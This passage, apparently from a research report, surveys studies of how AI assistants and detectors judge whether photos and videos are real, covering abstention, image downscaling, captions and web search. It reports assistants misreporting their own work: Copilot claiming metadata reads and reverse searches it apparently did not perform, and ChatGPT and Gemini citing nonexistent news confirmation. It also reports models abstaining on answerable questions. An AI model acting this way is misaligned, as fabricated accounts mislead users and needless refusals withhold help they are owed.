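A negative difference counts as zero, so a model that always abstains scores zero, as does one that never abstains. When the prompt did not mention abstaining, the best of 16 models scored 0.29. When the prompt told models to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, Gemini 3.1 Pro's abstention rate on unanswerable items rose from 30% to 83%, with almost no loss of accuracy. So the model could recognise many of these cases but usually answered them without that instruction.

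Models abstained less often when visual evidence was missing than when the question was faulty. In an earlier run, Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on 54.6% of questions with a false premise about the unpredictable scenes, but on only 6.5% of the videos that stopped too early. When models answered without enough evidence, they usually described things that were not in the video. This happened in 87% to 99% of such answers, based on samples of about 100 from each of six models.

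In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) made about half of 2,079 questions about images and documents unanswerable. The image questions came from a science and engineering test, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 1.2% of the unanswerable ones by default. A prompt that stressed the consequences of wrong answers raised this to 41.7%, while false abstentions rose to only about 5%.

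How often Sonnet abstained depended heavily on the kind of problem. On the documents, with the stronger prompt and step-by-step reasoning, it abstained on 86.4% of questions when the necessary evidence was missing, but on only 37.6% when the evidence contradicted itself, for example because of a false caption. This suggests it may also abstain too rarely on miscaptioned media, where the picture is intact but the caption is wrong.

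*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) tested ten models on conflicts between video, sound and text. Each item began with all three showing the same thing, such as a barking dog, and the researchers then replaced one, two or all three with something else. This produced 4,080 multiple-choice items, each with an option to abstain. When all three had changed, human annotators judged abstaining to be right about 98% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.0, abstained on about 81% of these items. Gemini 2.5 chose the right option only 60% of the time but gave its choices an average probability of 97%.

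Models also abstained when they had enough evidence. When two of the three sources were replaced, Gemini 2.0 abstained on 44% of the items, although the annotators thought the remaining source was nearly always enough to choose an answer. This may be less of a fault than it seems, because a person checking a suspicious clip has no list of possible answers and doesn't know which of three conflicting sources to believe, so they might be wise to abstain.

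Newer models abstain more readily. In *EarthRecord* (2026), a test on satellite images, every question allowed the answer "insufficient evidence". GPT-6 Astra gave that answer in all 36 runs where that was the correct answer, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 35. But Astra also gave it in 38.8% of runs on recognition questions that could be answered, compared with 4.2% for Opus.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gives an even clearer example of useless abstention. ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63% of multiple-choice science questions when the right answer was among the options. Removing the right answer raised its abstention rate by only 11 percentage points, and the average increase across eight models was 5 points. Most of Astra's abstentions therefore had little to do with whether a right answer was available.

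The difference between the two abstention rates shows how selective each model was:

| Test and model | Abstains when it should | Abstains when it should answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pramono and colleagues: Gemini 3.1 Pro, no mention of abstaining | 30% | 1.5% | 29 points |
| Pramono and colleagues: Gemini 3.1 Pro, told to abstain if necessary | 83% | 4% | 79 points |
| Al Nazi and colleagues: Gemini 2.0, three replaced or two | 81% | 44% | 38 points |
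| *EarthRecord*: GPT-6 Astra, recognition questions | 100% | 39% | 61 points |
| *EarthRecord*: Claude Opus 5.5, recognition questions | 97% | 4% | 93 points |
| *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*: ChatGPT Astra | 74% | 63% | 11 points |

The tasks differ too much to rank models across tests, but high abstention rates clearly don't guarantee good judgment.

Frequent abstention can still be worthwhile if mistakes are harmful enough. On the satellite questions that needed a map, Astra abstained in 58.5% of runs, and 98% of its answers were right. GPT-6 Sol abstained in 8.1% of runs, and 77.9% of its answers were right. In 100 runs, Astra would make about one mistake and Sol about 20, but Astra would abstain about 50 more times. Astra's results are therefore better if a wrong answer is more than about 2.6 times as bad as an abstention.

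These tests can't show whether models distinguish all four kinds of reply. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) points out that earlier studies, including those by Madhusudhan's and Pramono's teams, score abstention as a binary choice. Replying that a file can't be viewed could therefore get the same mark as replying that the evidence is balanced.

### What wrong "fake" verdicts cost

Dedicated detectors show what can happen when a tool cannot return an undecided verdict. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) tested five detectors on 15 authentic photographs related to the Iran war. The study, done for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, counted any score of 50% or more as "AI-generated", and 10 of the 75 verdicts (13.33%) were wrong. It also tested two edited versions of each photograph, one with better lighting and a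 blurred background and one with its meaning changed.

| Detector | Real photos called AI | Lightly edited photos called AI | Photos with changed meaning called AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 40% | 93% | 80% |
| ZeroGPT | 20% | 80% | 93% |
| AI or Not | 7% | 87% | 100% |
| Hive | 0% | 27% | 60% or 73% |
| Sightengine | 0% | 27% | 33% |

NewsGuard gives two inconsistent figures for Hive in the last column. The overall false-alarm rate of 13.33% is a poor guide to a typical detector, because nine of the ten false alarms came from ScamAI and ZeroGPT. Hive and Sightengine raised none, but 15 photographs are too few to prove that they rarely do. A detector that wrongly flags 18% of real photographs would still get 15 in a row right about 5% of the time.

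The lightly edited photographs may be closer to what people upload, since many uploaded pictures have been through a filter. AI or Not seems to have the best results except in the column for these photographs. Whether its 87% there is an error depends on whether the question is about AI editing or about the event shown, because these pictures had been altered with AI but still showed real events.

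Asking several detectors would have settled little, because at least one disagreed with the rest on 35 of the 45 images (78%). An assistant that abstained whenever they disagreed would have judged only the other 10.

A wrong verdict can also become evidence for a false story. After rumours that Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had been killed, he posted a video of himself in a café. The detector Hive rated it 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, and social media users cited this as proof that he was dead. Other footage of the café confirmed the video was authentic, and Blachez and colleagues think a filter or light edit had probably misled the detector. The cost rule would not have helped, since 96.9% is above the limit for saying "fake".

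### How verdicts sway people

People often follow a detector when they are unsure. Farooq and de Vreese (2025), in *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI*, showed 292 British adults ten images each, for ten seconds per image. Participants then saw the verdict of Hive, a detector, and could change their answers. They changed 41% of their answers about realistic-looking images and 34% of those about less realistic ones. Less confident people changed their answers more often. But the study included only images that Hive had judged correctly, so it doesn't show whether people would have resisted a wrong verdict.

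*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports a study in which 705 Americans checked political headlines with chatbots based on GPT-5.1. When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in it fell by about 1 point on a five-point scale, roughly as much as trust rose when the chatbot correctly called a true headline true.

But people don't always defer to a confident AI. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), 373 people saw an AI's judgments about whether written statements were deceptive. The more confident the AI was, the more they disagreed with it, especially when it predicted deception. Accusing a person of lying may feel more serious than calling a picture fake, so the result might not apply to images.

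Abstentions also affect what people believe. In the study by He and colleagues, "Unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines by 0.49 points in one experiment and 0.66 in the other. Trust in true headlines fell by 0.63 points in the first but rose by 0.19 in the second. DeVerna and colleagues found that belief in false headlines rose by 9 percentage points when ChatGPT's answer was uncertain, but that result comes from only two headlines.

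The increase may have been reasonable, because ChatGPT was unsure about 13 true headlines and two false ones. For these headlines, an "unsure" answer was a sign that the story was true. An assistant that abstains more often on one kind of picture gives users a similar clue, even if it doesn't intend to express a view.

### Abstaining about genuine evidence

Abstaining is most justified when an assistant has only the pixels to go on and the suspected generator makes fakes that models almost never catch. But an assistant can also use "I can't tell" to avoid being wrong. If it abstains on everything, someone with a genuine photograph of a crime gets the same reply as someone with a forgery. The culprit can then say that even the AI could not confirm the photograph. That claim is weaker than a false "AI-generated" verdict, but it may be enough for an audience that already wants to dismiss the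 evidence.

"I cannot tell" is harder to misuse when it covers only the question the evidence leaves open. For the Netanyahu video, an assistant could have said that the blurred background might come from a filter or an edit, and that the pixels alone could not show which. It could then have compared the café with other footage and said the place matched. People claiming he was dead would have found much less to quote in that reply than in a score of 96.9% or a bare "I can't tell".

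## Thumbnails, screenshots and sampled video frames

People often upload a copy of a copy, which a social network may have compressed and someone may have cropped or screenshotted. The assistant may then shrink the image to fit the model's input limit, and it usually samples only some of a video's frames. Each step destroys evidence about whether the original was real, and the model can't recover that evidence by examining the copy more closely.

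### How much of a file reaches the model

A 4,032 × 3,024 phone photo has about 12.2 million pixels. Anthropic's developer guide *Vision* gives the image limits for recent Claude models as 2,576 pixels on the longer side and 4,784 visual tokens, each covering 28 × 28 pixels. Under the resizing rule in Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, the photo shrinks to 2,212 × 1,659 pixels, which takes 79 × 60 = 4,740 tokens. The model receives 3.7 million pixels, or 30% of the original.

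The table applies the rules that Anthropic and OpenAI publish to the same photo:

| Model and setting | Size the model reads | Share of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 4,032 × 3,024 | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" detail | about 1,830 × 1,370 | about 21% |
| GPT-6 Astra, "low" detail | 512 × 384 | 1.6% |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,212 × 1,659 | 30% |
| Earlier Claude models | 1,269 × 952 | 10% |
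| GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, default | 1,024 × 768 | 6% |

These limits apply to developers who send images directly to the models, and a chat app may shrink an upload further. The limits have also risen quickly. GPT-5.1, which missed two-thirds of the fakes in Tan and colleagues' study, would process about a sixteenth as many pixels of this image as GPT-6 Astra does, although the pictures in that study may have been smaller.

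A higher limit doesn't help if the uploaded copy is already small. Suppose a friend sends this photo through a messaging app, and someone screenshots it at 1,080 pixels wide. The photo in the screenshot is 1,080 × 810 pixels, which is 7% of the original's pixels. A thumbnail 320 pixels wide has 0.6%. GPT-6 Astra and the recent Claude models would both read the screenshot at full size, but that wouldn't recover the lost detail.

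Video loses far more detail than still images. Google says Gemini samples one frame per second by default and warns that this can miss details in rapid motion. A ten-second clip at 30 frames per second has 300 frames, so the model receives only ten of them, or 3.3%. Each frame also gets less detail: for Gemini 3 and 4 models, Google's *Media resolution* lists 1,120 tokens for a still image but only 70 for a video frame, so the ten frames together get fewer tokens than one photograph.

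If a hand has six fingers for a fifth of a second, sampling one frame per second has a one in five chance of catching it. Developers can set a higher frame rate, and some newer Gemini Flash models have an "agentic" mode in which the model selects which parts of a clip to load and in how much detail. This could help catch a brief mistake, but only if the model loads the right moment. Claude reads only the first frame of an animated image. OpenAI's image guide lists only still formats as accepted, so a developer who wants a verdict on a clip would have to extract frames first.

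### Which clues go first

| Clue | What removes or weakens it | In a small copy |
|---|---|---|
| File metadata | Screenshots; OpenAI's and Anthropic's models don't read it anyway | Gone |
| Sensor noise | Resizing, compression | Mostly gone |
| Fine texture, such as pores and fabric | Resizing, compression | Mostly gone |
| Flicker between frames | Frame sampling | Gone |
| Mistakes near the edge of the scene | Cropping | Gone if outside the crop |
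| Large, readable text | Extreme shrinking | Usually remains |
| Composition and the direction of light | Cropping | Mostly remains |
| Implausible events | Cropping, missed frames | Usually remains |

Cameras leave a faint random pattern of noise in a photograph, and resizing weakens it by averaging pixels together. Each pixel in the screenshot above stands for about 14 pixels in the original. If the resizing is a simple average and the noise in each pixel is independent, the noise falls to 1/√14, or about a quarter, of its original strength.

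At low resolution, only coarse structure survives, according to *INSIGHT* (2025). JPEG compression, the usual kind for photographs, also destroys fine texture, as *FAIR* (2026) explains. Heavy compression adds a grid of blocks 8 pixels wide, which a model or a person might mistake for a sign of AI generation.

Cropping leaves the remaining pixels intact but can remove the best evidence. In the altered photograph of the state dinner, Novak noticed, among other oddities, that Cook's face, across the table from Musk, was warped. A crop showing only Musk and his cutlery would have left out Cook's face.

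### What a thumbnail can support

The odds formula from the state dinner example shows how confidence should change as clues disappear. In an invented example, 70% of the pictures people ask about are real, and at full size, 90% of real photographs and 20% of fakes have natural-looking texture. Seeing that texture multiplies the odds that a picture is real by 4.5, which raises the probability from 70% to 91%.

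A thumbnail shows hardly any texture. Perhaps 98% of real photographs and 90% of fakes look natural at that size, so looking natural multiplies the odds that a picture is real by only 1.09 and raises the probability from 70% to 72%. An assistant that answers "real, 91%" about the thumbnail is overconfident, even though it has described the picture correctly. Without an estimate of what share of such pictures are real, it has almost no basis for a percentage and would do better to ask for a larger copy.

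A thumbnail can still support a confident "AI" verdict, because some mistakes are visible at any size. A street sign might be gibberish, or a tomato might keep its shape after someone slices it. Finding no such mistake is much weaker evidence that a picture is real.

The small copy may also help in finding a better one. *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) cites evidence that detection tends to be more reliable on the first copy of an image found online, which is probably closest to the original upload.

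### Pictures shared online or photographed from a screen

In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, Li, Wang and colleagues tested how real-world copying affects the detection of AI-generated images. They sent 10,000 real and 10,000 AI-generated images through social and messaging platforms two to six times each. They also re-captured every image by scanning a printout or photographing a printout, a screen or a projection. Ten models then judged whether the originals and both kinds of copy were AI-generated, using only the pixels.

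The table gives results for four of the models. Each cell lists the results for originals, shared copies and re-captured copies, in that order. The d′ values are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | AI images caught | Real images accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96%, 79%, 69% | 93%, 90%, 77% | 3.2, 2.1, 1.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85%, 71%, 62% | 95%, 96%, 85% | 2.6, 2.3, 1.4 |
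| Gemini 2 Flash | 72%, 52%, 46% | 98%, 97%, 97% | 2.7, 2.0, 1.8 |
| Grok 2 | 46%, 52%, 48% | 92%, 94%, 82% | 1.3, 1.6, 0.9 |

With half the images real, GPT-4o's "real" verdicts were right 96% of the time on originals, 81% on shared copies and 71% on re-captured images (photographs of screens and printouts). If it had given 95% confidence for every "real" verdict, it would have been well calibrated on the originals but 24 points overconfident on the re-captured images. Li and colleagues did not ask the models for confidence figures, so GPT-4o's actual calibration is unknown.

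These models and most of the generators are now old. The newest models would probably do better on the originals, but the copies would still lack the same evidence. Li and colleagues recovered some accuracy by warning the models about the effects of copying and telling them to concentrate on the content. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 85% to 88% on shared copies and from 73% to 79% on re-captured ones.

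Some dedicated detectors missed nearly all the AI images once they had been shared or re-captured. One called SAFE caught 98% of the AI originals but under 1% of the shared copies. Another, DIRE, caught about 90% of both originals and shared copies but only 1.4% of the re-captured ones. *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) retested detectors on the same images and found that simple classifiers built on newer general-purpose vision models did much better on the copies. The best was right about 72% of the time on both kinds.

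The file format can also make a detector look better than it is. In *TextRich* (2026), a test of generated posters, screenshots and similar images, the AI images were lossless PNGs, while some of the real ones were JPEGs. A detector could score well partly by treating traces of compression as a sign of authenticity. It would then fail once someone compressed the fakes, and compression was the most damaging of the three kinds of processing the researchers tried.

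An assistant's answer can also depend on which copy it is given. In a test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, verdicts differed between a downloaded copy and a screenshot.

### Whether confidence falls along with accuracy

Li and colleagues had 192 people judge 120 images each and rate their certainty. Before any training, average accuracy fell from 69% on originals to 55% on both shared and re-captured copies. The share of judgments rated "somewhat" or "very" certain fell from 52% on originals to 38% on shared copies and 23% on re-captured ones. People apparently noticed that the copies gave them less evidence, but they were much less certain about re-captured copies than shared ones even though they were equally accurate on both.

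Of the people who judged pictures of wars, disasters and other news topics, 89% said they leaned towards "AI-generated" when they couldn't decide. But on the shared copies, this group said 79% of the real pictures and 77% of the fakes were real, so they could barely tell the two apart.

The evidence for models comes from questions about what an image shows. *Know What You do not Know* (2025) tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on increasingly damaged images. In one example, confidence fell as the damage grew but was still too high. Ferdous, summarising the results, reports that calibration error rose with the damage and that models that more often refused to answer were better calibrated.

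Ferdous's own test on food photographs suggests why a model might stay confident about a thumbnail. Shrinking the photographs to 15% of their width and enlarging them again lowered Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy by only 7 points, and very heavy JPEG compression lowered it by 4, probably because food such as a bowl of soup is recognisable without fine texture. A model that can name everything in a small copy as well as in the original may also stay confident when judging whether the picture is real, although the missing texture matters much more for that judgement. Nobody seems to have tested this directly with current assistants.

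Correcting a model's confidence using clean originals may also fail on damaged copies. Ferdous fitted a standard correction, temperature scaling, to clean photographs and applied it to damaged ones. The correction reduced the calibration error to almost nothing in most conditions, but raised it from 0.65 to 0.76 on the darkest photographs, where the model was already far too confident.

### Judging a clip from eight frames

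Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *VideoASMR-Bench*, tested newer models on close-up videos of people cutting, tapping and brushing things. Each model received eight evenly spaced frames from the clip, plus the sound if it could process audio. Gemini 3 Pro was right 71% of the time, GPT-5 56% and ten human judges 88%. The people watched the whole video, so part of the gap may come from the missing frames. The paper's introduction describes the gap with F1 scores of 45 and 70, but accuracy is the safer comparison because three of the four F1 scores behind Gemini 3 Pro's average are identical to Gemini 2.5 Pro's, which looks like a copying error.

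Most models tended to answer "real". On clips from Google's Veo 3.1, four slightly older models detected only 13% of the fakes on average. Adding the sound raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's detection rate on these clips from 17% to 25%. Sound can be a useful clue because frame sampling doesn't remove it, and generated sound often fails to match the action.

The models' success at detecting videos from Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, depended mostly on a visible mark, a logo that moves around the frame. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 96% of the clips with the mark and 25% of those without it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 79% and 25%. The mark is good evidence, though Wang and colleagues call it a shortcut. It also survives shrinking and frame sampling.

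Giving a model more frames may not be enough for it to judge a video well. In *GenVideoLens*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models about 15 kinds of flaw in short AI-generated clips. When they gave two open models with 8 billion parameters the frames in order, shuffled or repeated, the results hardly changed. Supplying every frame instead of eight helped with some kinds of flaw and hurt with others. These two models evidently treated the frames as a set of stills and made little use of motion. The experiment did not include larger models, which may use the order of frames better.

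Zou and colleagues also found that the leading models did best on some of the clues that copying destroys first. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1, of 0.67 and 0.68 for spotting unnatural texture. They scored much lower on flaws that are more likely to survive in a small copy, with 0.17 and 0.16 for events that make no sense in the real world and 0.19 or less for errors in lighting and reflections. LLaVA-OneVision, a much weaker model, scored 0.56 for such events. The scoring may explain part of this pattern, since F1 also depends on how common each flaw is and how readily a model reports one.

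Giving a model a list of things to check can simply change which answer it favours. When Zou and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B go through all 15 kinds of flaw before answering, its accuracy rose from 58% to 80% because it called every clip AI-generated, and four-fifths of them were. It misjudged all 100 real clips, and its balanced accuracy fell from 70% to 50%.

### Twenty Sora videos and three assistants

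*AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) describes NewsGuard's January 2026 test, the best-known test of released assistants on video. Analysts used Sora to make 20 videos of false claims that had spread online. They uploaded each video to Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, once with Sora's visible watermark and once without it, and asked both "is this real" and "is this AI-generated". Each assistant gave 40 answers for each version.

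| Assistant | Failed without the mark | Failed with the mark | Admitted it could not detect AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% | 10% |

The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* presumes that the models were Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

Some answers added false evidence. One unmarked video appeared to show a US immigration agent arresting a six-year-old. ChatGPT and Gemini said that news sources confirmed the incident or were consistent with it, and placed it at the border with Mexico. All three assistants vouched for a video of a Delta employee throwing a passenger off a plane for wearing a "Make America Great Again" hat. Grok misread the mark on a video about Pakistan sending fighter jets to Iran, and described the clip as a segment from "Sora News", which doesn't exist.

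When the assistants recognised marked videos, they usually cited the mark and then listed other signs, such as distortions and unnatural lighting. They seldom identified the unmarked versions, so those signs probably contributed little to the verdict. Chomnalez and Marchl also noticed that the mark seemed to prompt more thorough searches for fact-checks.

NewsGuard counted a refusal to answer as a failure, so an assistant that said "I can't tell" every time would have failed 100% of the tests. That makes sense for measuring how many fakes an assistant catches, but the failure rates don't separate careful answers from wrong ones. Chomnalez and Marchl don't say how many failures were refusals. The assistants rarely admitted they couldn't tell, though, and Chomnalez and Marchl describe confident denials as more typical.

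NewsGuard also tested no real videos, so its results can't show how often the assistants call real videos fake or how well they tell real from fake. Twenty videos are also too few to rank the assistants precisely. Gemini identified the unmarked videos as fake in 9 of 40 answers and ChatGPT in 3 of 40, but that difference could be due to luck, especially since each video counts twice.

OpenAI's Niko Felix acknowledged that ChatGPT can't tell whether something was made by AI, but did not explain why it rarely tells users so. If Felix was right, ChatGPT should have said it couldn't tell in nearly every case without a visible mark, but it did so in only 2.5% of tests. Google's Elijah Lawal pointed to Gemini's check for Google's own SynthID watermark and said, "We've only announced verification for content generated with Google AI for now." In five extra tests, Gemini recognised all five images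 from Google's own generator, even without their visible mark. xAI, which makes Grok, did not reply to two emails.

Claude was not in the test, but Anthropic's developer guide similarly warns that Claude can't determine whether an image is AI-generated. This is more pessimistic than the portrait results, where Claude Fable 5 did far better than chance. Few people who upload a photo to a chat app will have read the guide.

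The Decoder gave ChatGPT a Sora clip that carried content credentials, and ChatGPT confidently replied that the clip had none. According to OpenAI's image guide, its models don't process file metadata, where such credentials are stored. Unless ChatGPT had a separate tool for reading them, it should have said that it couldn't check.

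## Captions, surrounding text and web search

A caption gives an assistant a claim to check, which the pixels alone often don't. The caption "Elon Musk's helicopter is blocking the road" names a person and an event, so the assistant can search for reports and may learn that the helicopter was on a medical call. Without the caption, it could look for signs of AI generation but would have no reason to ask whose helicopter it was. Many of the claims that fact-checkers look into don't involve AI. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) puts AI-generated content at nearly a quarter of what the British fact-checking organisation checks.

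The caption can also cause mistakes, because the model reads it together with the picture and may describe what the caption says instead of what the picture shows.

### When the text contradicts the picture

In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (September 2026), Lai and Huang tested this with 499 AI-made pictures of scenes that defy common sense. For each picture, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question, the correct answer and a false sentence describing a more ordinary scene. In an invented example, the picture shows a dog walking a man on a lead, and the sentence says that a man is walking his dog. Six models answered the questions, and another model graded their answers against the picture.

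| Model | Picture only | Picture and false sentence | Describe first, read the sentence later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 7.9% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3% | 66.7% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 35.7% | 41.7% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 52.3% | 79.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1% | 49.3% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 56.2% | 77.8% | 68.0% |

GPT-5.1 repeated or agreed with the false sentence in 92% of its answers, even though its instructions were to prioritize the picture. The other models did so in 14% to 54% of their answers. On ordinary photographs, a false sentence lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy from 64% to 39%.

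The other five models did better with a false sentence than with no text. Lai and Huang suggest that even a false sentence can help a model work out what the question is about. But of the two prompts, only the one with the sentence told the model to trust the picture, and that instruction may have caused much of the improvement.

GPT-5.1's result also depends on who wrote the false sentences. When GPT-4o rewrote them for 100 of the pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68%. So the 7.9% figure shows how badly a false caption can mislead GPT-5.1, but it isn't a general estimate of its performance with false captions.

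For the last column, the model first described the picture without seeing the sentence. A second call then received the description and the sentence, but not the picture, and was told to favour a confident description over text that contradicted it. Most of GPT-5.1's improvement came from splitting the task into two calls. Its accuracy was 63.7% when the first call could see the sentence, and hiding the sentence from that call added 20.5 points. Kimi did slightly worse when the sentence was hidden.

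A chat user can do something similar by uploading the picture without its caption and asking what it shows, then starting a new conversation and giving the caption along with the first answer. Nobody seems to have tested whether this helps assistants judge if a picture is real. Lai and Huang count the picture as correct by design, but someone checking a possible fake can't assume that the picture is more trustworthy than the text.

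### Why a blurred picture gives the caption more influence

A model can follow the text without being biased towards text. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) gave four small open models 2,765 questions, each with a picture and a passage that supported different answers. They blurred the pictures and replaced words in the passages with random ones, both to varying degrees. The models' answers shifted gradually towards whichever source was less damaged.

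A simple formula predicted most of this behaviour:

log-odds of the text's answer = β_T × e_T + β_V × e_V + π₀

Here e_T is how strongly the text favours the answer it suggests, and e_V is how strongly the picture favours that same answer, with a negative value if it favours the other one. The researchers measured both by showing the model one source at a time. π₀ is the model's leaning before it sees either source. The weights β_T and β_V are how heavily the model counts each source when it has both. If both weights are 1, this is the logarithmic form of the odds formula from the state dinner example.

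Suppose a sharp picture favours Spain over Italy by 9 to 1, while the caption favours Italy by 4 to 1. With equal weights and no prior leaning, the combined odds are 9 to 4 for Spain, or 69%. If blur reduces the picture's evidence to 2 to 1, the combined odds become 2 to 1 for Italy. The model now follows the caption, even though it still weights both sources equally. If it gave the caption a weight of 1.5, the caption would count as 8 to 1, and the combined odds with the sharp picture would be only 9 to 8 for Spain.

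Barua and colleagues set the formula's weights using cases where at most one source was damaged, then used it to predict the results when both were. It accounted for 80% to 86% of the variation in three models and 69% in the fourth. On questions about documents, mild blur was enough to make Qwen3.5-4B switch from the picture's answer to the text's, probably because small print quickly becomes unreadable. An assistant is therefore likely to rely more on the caption when it gets a thumbnail or a poor screenshot, which is also when it is least able to notice that the caption is wrong.

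How much weight a caption deserves depends on who wrote it. An agency's caption is good evidence of place and date, but an anonymous post may be what the user doubts. A label naming the source can also reverse an assistant's verdict on the picture. A caption that fits the picture proves little, because anyone who reuses an old clip to support a false story will choose one that fits.

### Matching pixels and searching for a description

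One way to search for where a picture came from is a reverse image search, such as TinEye, which turns the picture's colours, shapes and textures into a digital fingerprint and looks for the same fingerprint in a database. It can find the picture even if its caption has changed. The other way is to search for a written description of the picture, which finds pages about anything that fits the description.

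CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* reports that in 2025 chatbots relied mostly on descriptions of the images. One ChatGPT model mistook a photograph of a house damaged by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco for one from the early weeks of the war in Ukraine. The article compares the Moroccan photograph with one from Kharkiv that also shows a kitchen with a partly collapsed ceiling.

Searching by description is more useful when a picture isn't online yet, because a reverse image search has nothing to match. The investigative group Bellingcat found that some ChatGPT models were better than Google Lens at working out where photographs were taken. But a description search is a poor way to detect alterations. A search for "Trump and Xi at a White House state dinner" brings up the same reports whether the picture is the Getty original or the version with Musk's silverware.

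### Ten press photographs and seven chatbots

The CJR article describes an August 2025 test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. Researchers gave seven chatbots (Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and two ChatGPT models) ten genuine news photographs by agency photojournalists. They asked whether each photograph was real, who took it, and where and when. A fact-checker could have found these details fairly quickly with a reverse image search.

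Only 14 of the 280 queries produced the right location, date and photographer. GPT-5, the newest model, got all three right just over a quarter of the time, which would be about 11 of the 14 correct answers if the queries were divided evenly among the models.

One photograph showed the October 2024 floods in Valencia, Spain. Perplexity picked out the building style, the muddy water and a Spanish-looking licence plate, and correctly identified the place, date and photographer. This was the only one of the ten photographs that it got fully right. Grok picked out many of the same clues but gave too much weight to a shirt reading "Venice Beach". Since the other clues pointed to Europe, it concluded that the photograph showed floods in Venice, Italy. People wear shirts like that everywhere, so the shirt should hardly have changed the odds between Valencia and Venice.

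Every chatbot labeled at least one of the real photographs AI-generated, and ChatGPT's o4-mini-high mislabeled six. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza on the grounds that a "thorough reverse search" had not found it in news outlets or photo agencies, where such a striking scene would probably have appeared.

That argument works only if the search usually finds genuine published photographs. Suppose the search never finds a match for a fake. A failed search then multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by

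1 / (share of genuine photographs that the search fails to find)

GPT-5 failed to fully trace nearly three-quarters of the photographs, so a failed search multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by about 1.4. If the picture was equally likely to be real or fake before the search, the probability that it is fake rises to about 58%. GPT-5 may have found some of the photographs but got a detail wrong, in which case a failed search would be stronger evidence that a picture is fake. If a search found 95% of genuine published photographs, a failed search would multiply the odds by 20.

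It's also hard to know whether a chatbot ran the search it describes. Copilot claimed to have read the metadata of a screenshot that had none and to have used several reverse image search tools. It then attributed a photograph of the Myanmar earthquake to a "John Smith" at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. A link to a page containing the same picture is much better evidence of a search than the chatbot's description, because the user can open the link.

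The chatbots' wording was also a poor guide to whether their answers were correct. They often hedged correct answers with "likely" or "appears to be" but gave some wrong ones confidently. Turning on features such as Deep Research led to more answers, though not necessarily more correct ones.

All ten photographs were genuine, so a chatbot that called every picture real would have scored perfectly on authenticity. (NewsGuard's Sora test had the opposite problem, since all its videos were fake.) The results are also from 2025, and the assistants now run on much newer models. GPT-5 already linked to pages with the exact photograph in some cases, apparently through reverse image search.

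Web search can increase false alarms. In *MERIT*, Shopnil, Duwal and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini check 1,000 pairs of pictures and headlines in separate steps for signs of AI, a mismatch between picture and headline, and false claims. The last step used web search. Adding the search raised the share of false headlines caught from 69% to 84%, but it also raised false alarms on authentic news from 24% to 34%. Balanced accuracy was slightly better without it. The system accepted a pair only if the search supported the headline, so a true story with little coverage could be rejected.

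### Full Fact's trial of claims in circulation

From February to July 2026, Full Fact tested Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three Gemini models on claims it was about to debunk. Reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim and asked it shortly before their article came out and again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. A single error could involve several models.

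In 14 of the first 33 cases, at least one model called a fake or edited picture or video genuine. One was a fake picture of the window through which a passenger had nearly been sucked out of a Ryanair plane. In another 12, models misidentified existing material, including a video game clip and a scene from an Egyptian television series. Six involved errors about claims made in words. In the remaining case, Gemini 3.1 Pro said genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated.

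Some models repeated the false story attached to a miscaptioned photograph or video, while others invented a new one. For a photograph of a traffic jam in Armenia, Grok said people were trying to leave Crimea because of fuel shortages, and Gemini 2.5 Pro said it was the 2023 Burning Man festival in Nevada. ChatGPT said that a video of a fire in Glasgow "matches footage first posted by Israeli outlet N12 on October 26, 2024", and named a street in Tel Aviv. An exact date and street suggest that the assistant found the original, which makes a wrong answer more convincing.

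Published fact-checks often led the models to correct their answers. Every model that had accepted the Ryanair picture as real rejected it after Full Fact's article appeared. Grok cited Full Fact when it corrected itself about an AI image of burning ambulances, and a Gemini model did the same for a false claim that the commentator Katie Hopkins had confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons. But Gemini 3.1 Pro still called the market fire AI-generated, and Grok still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant.

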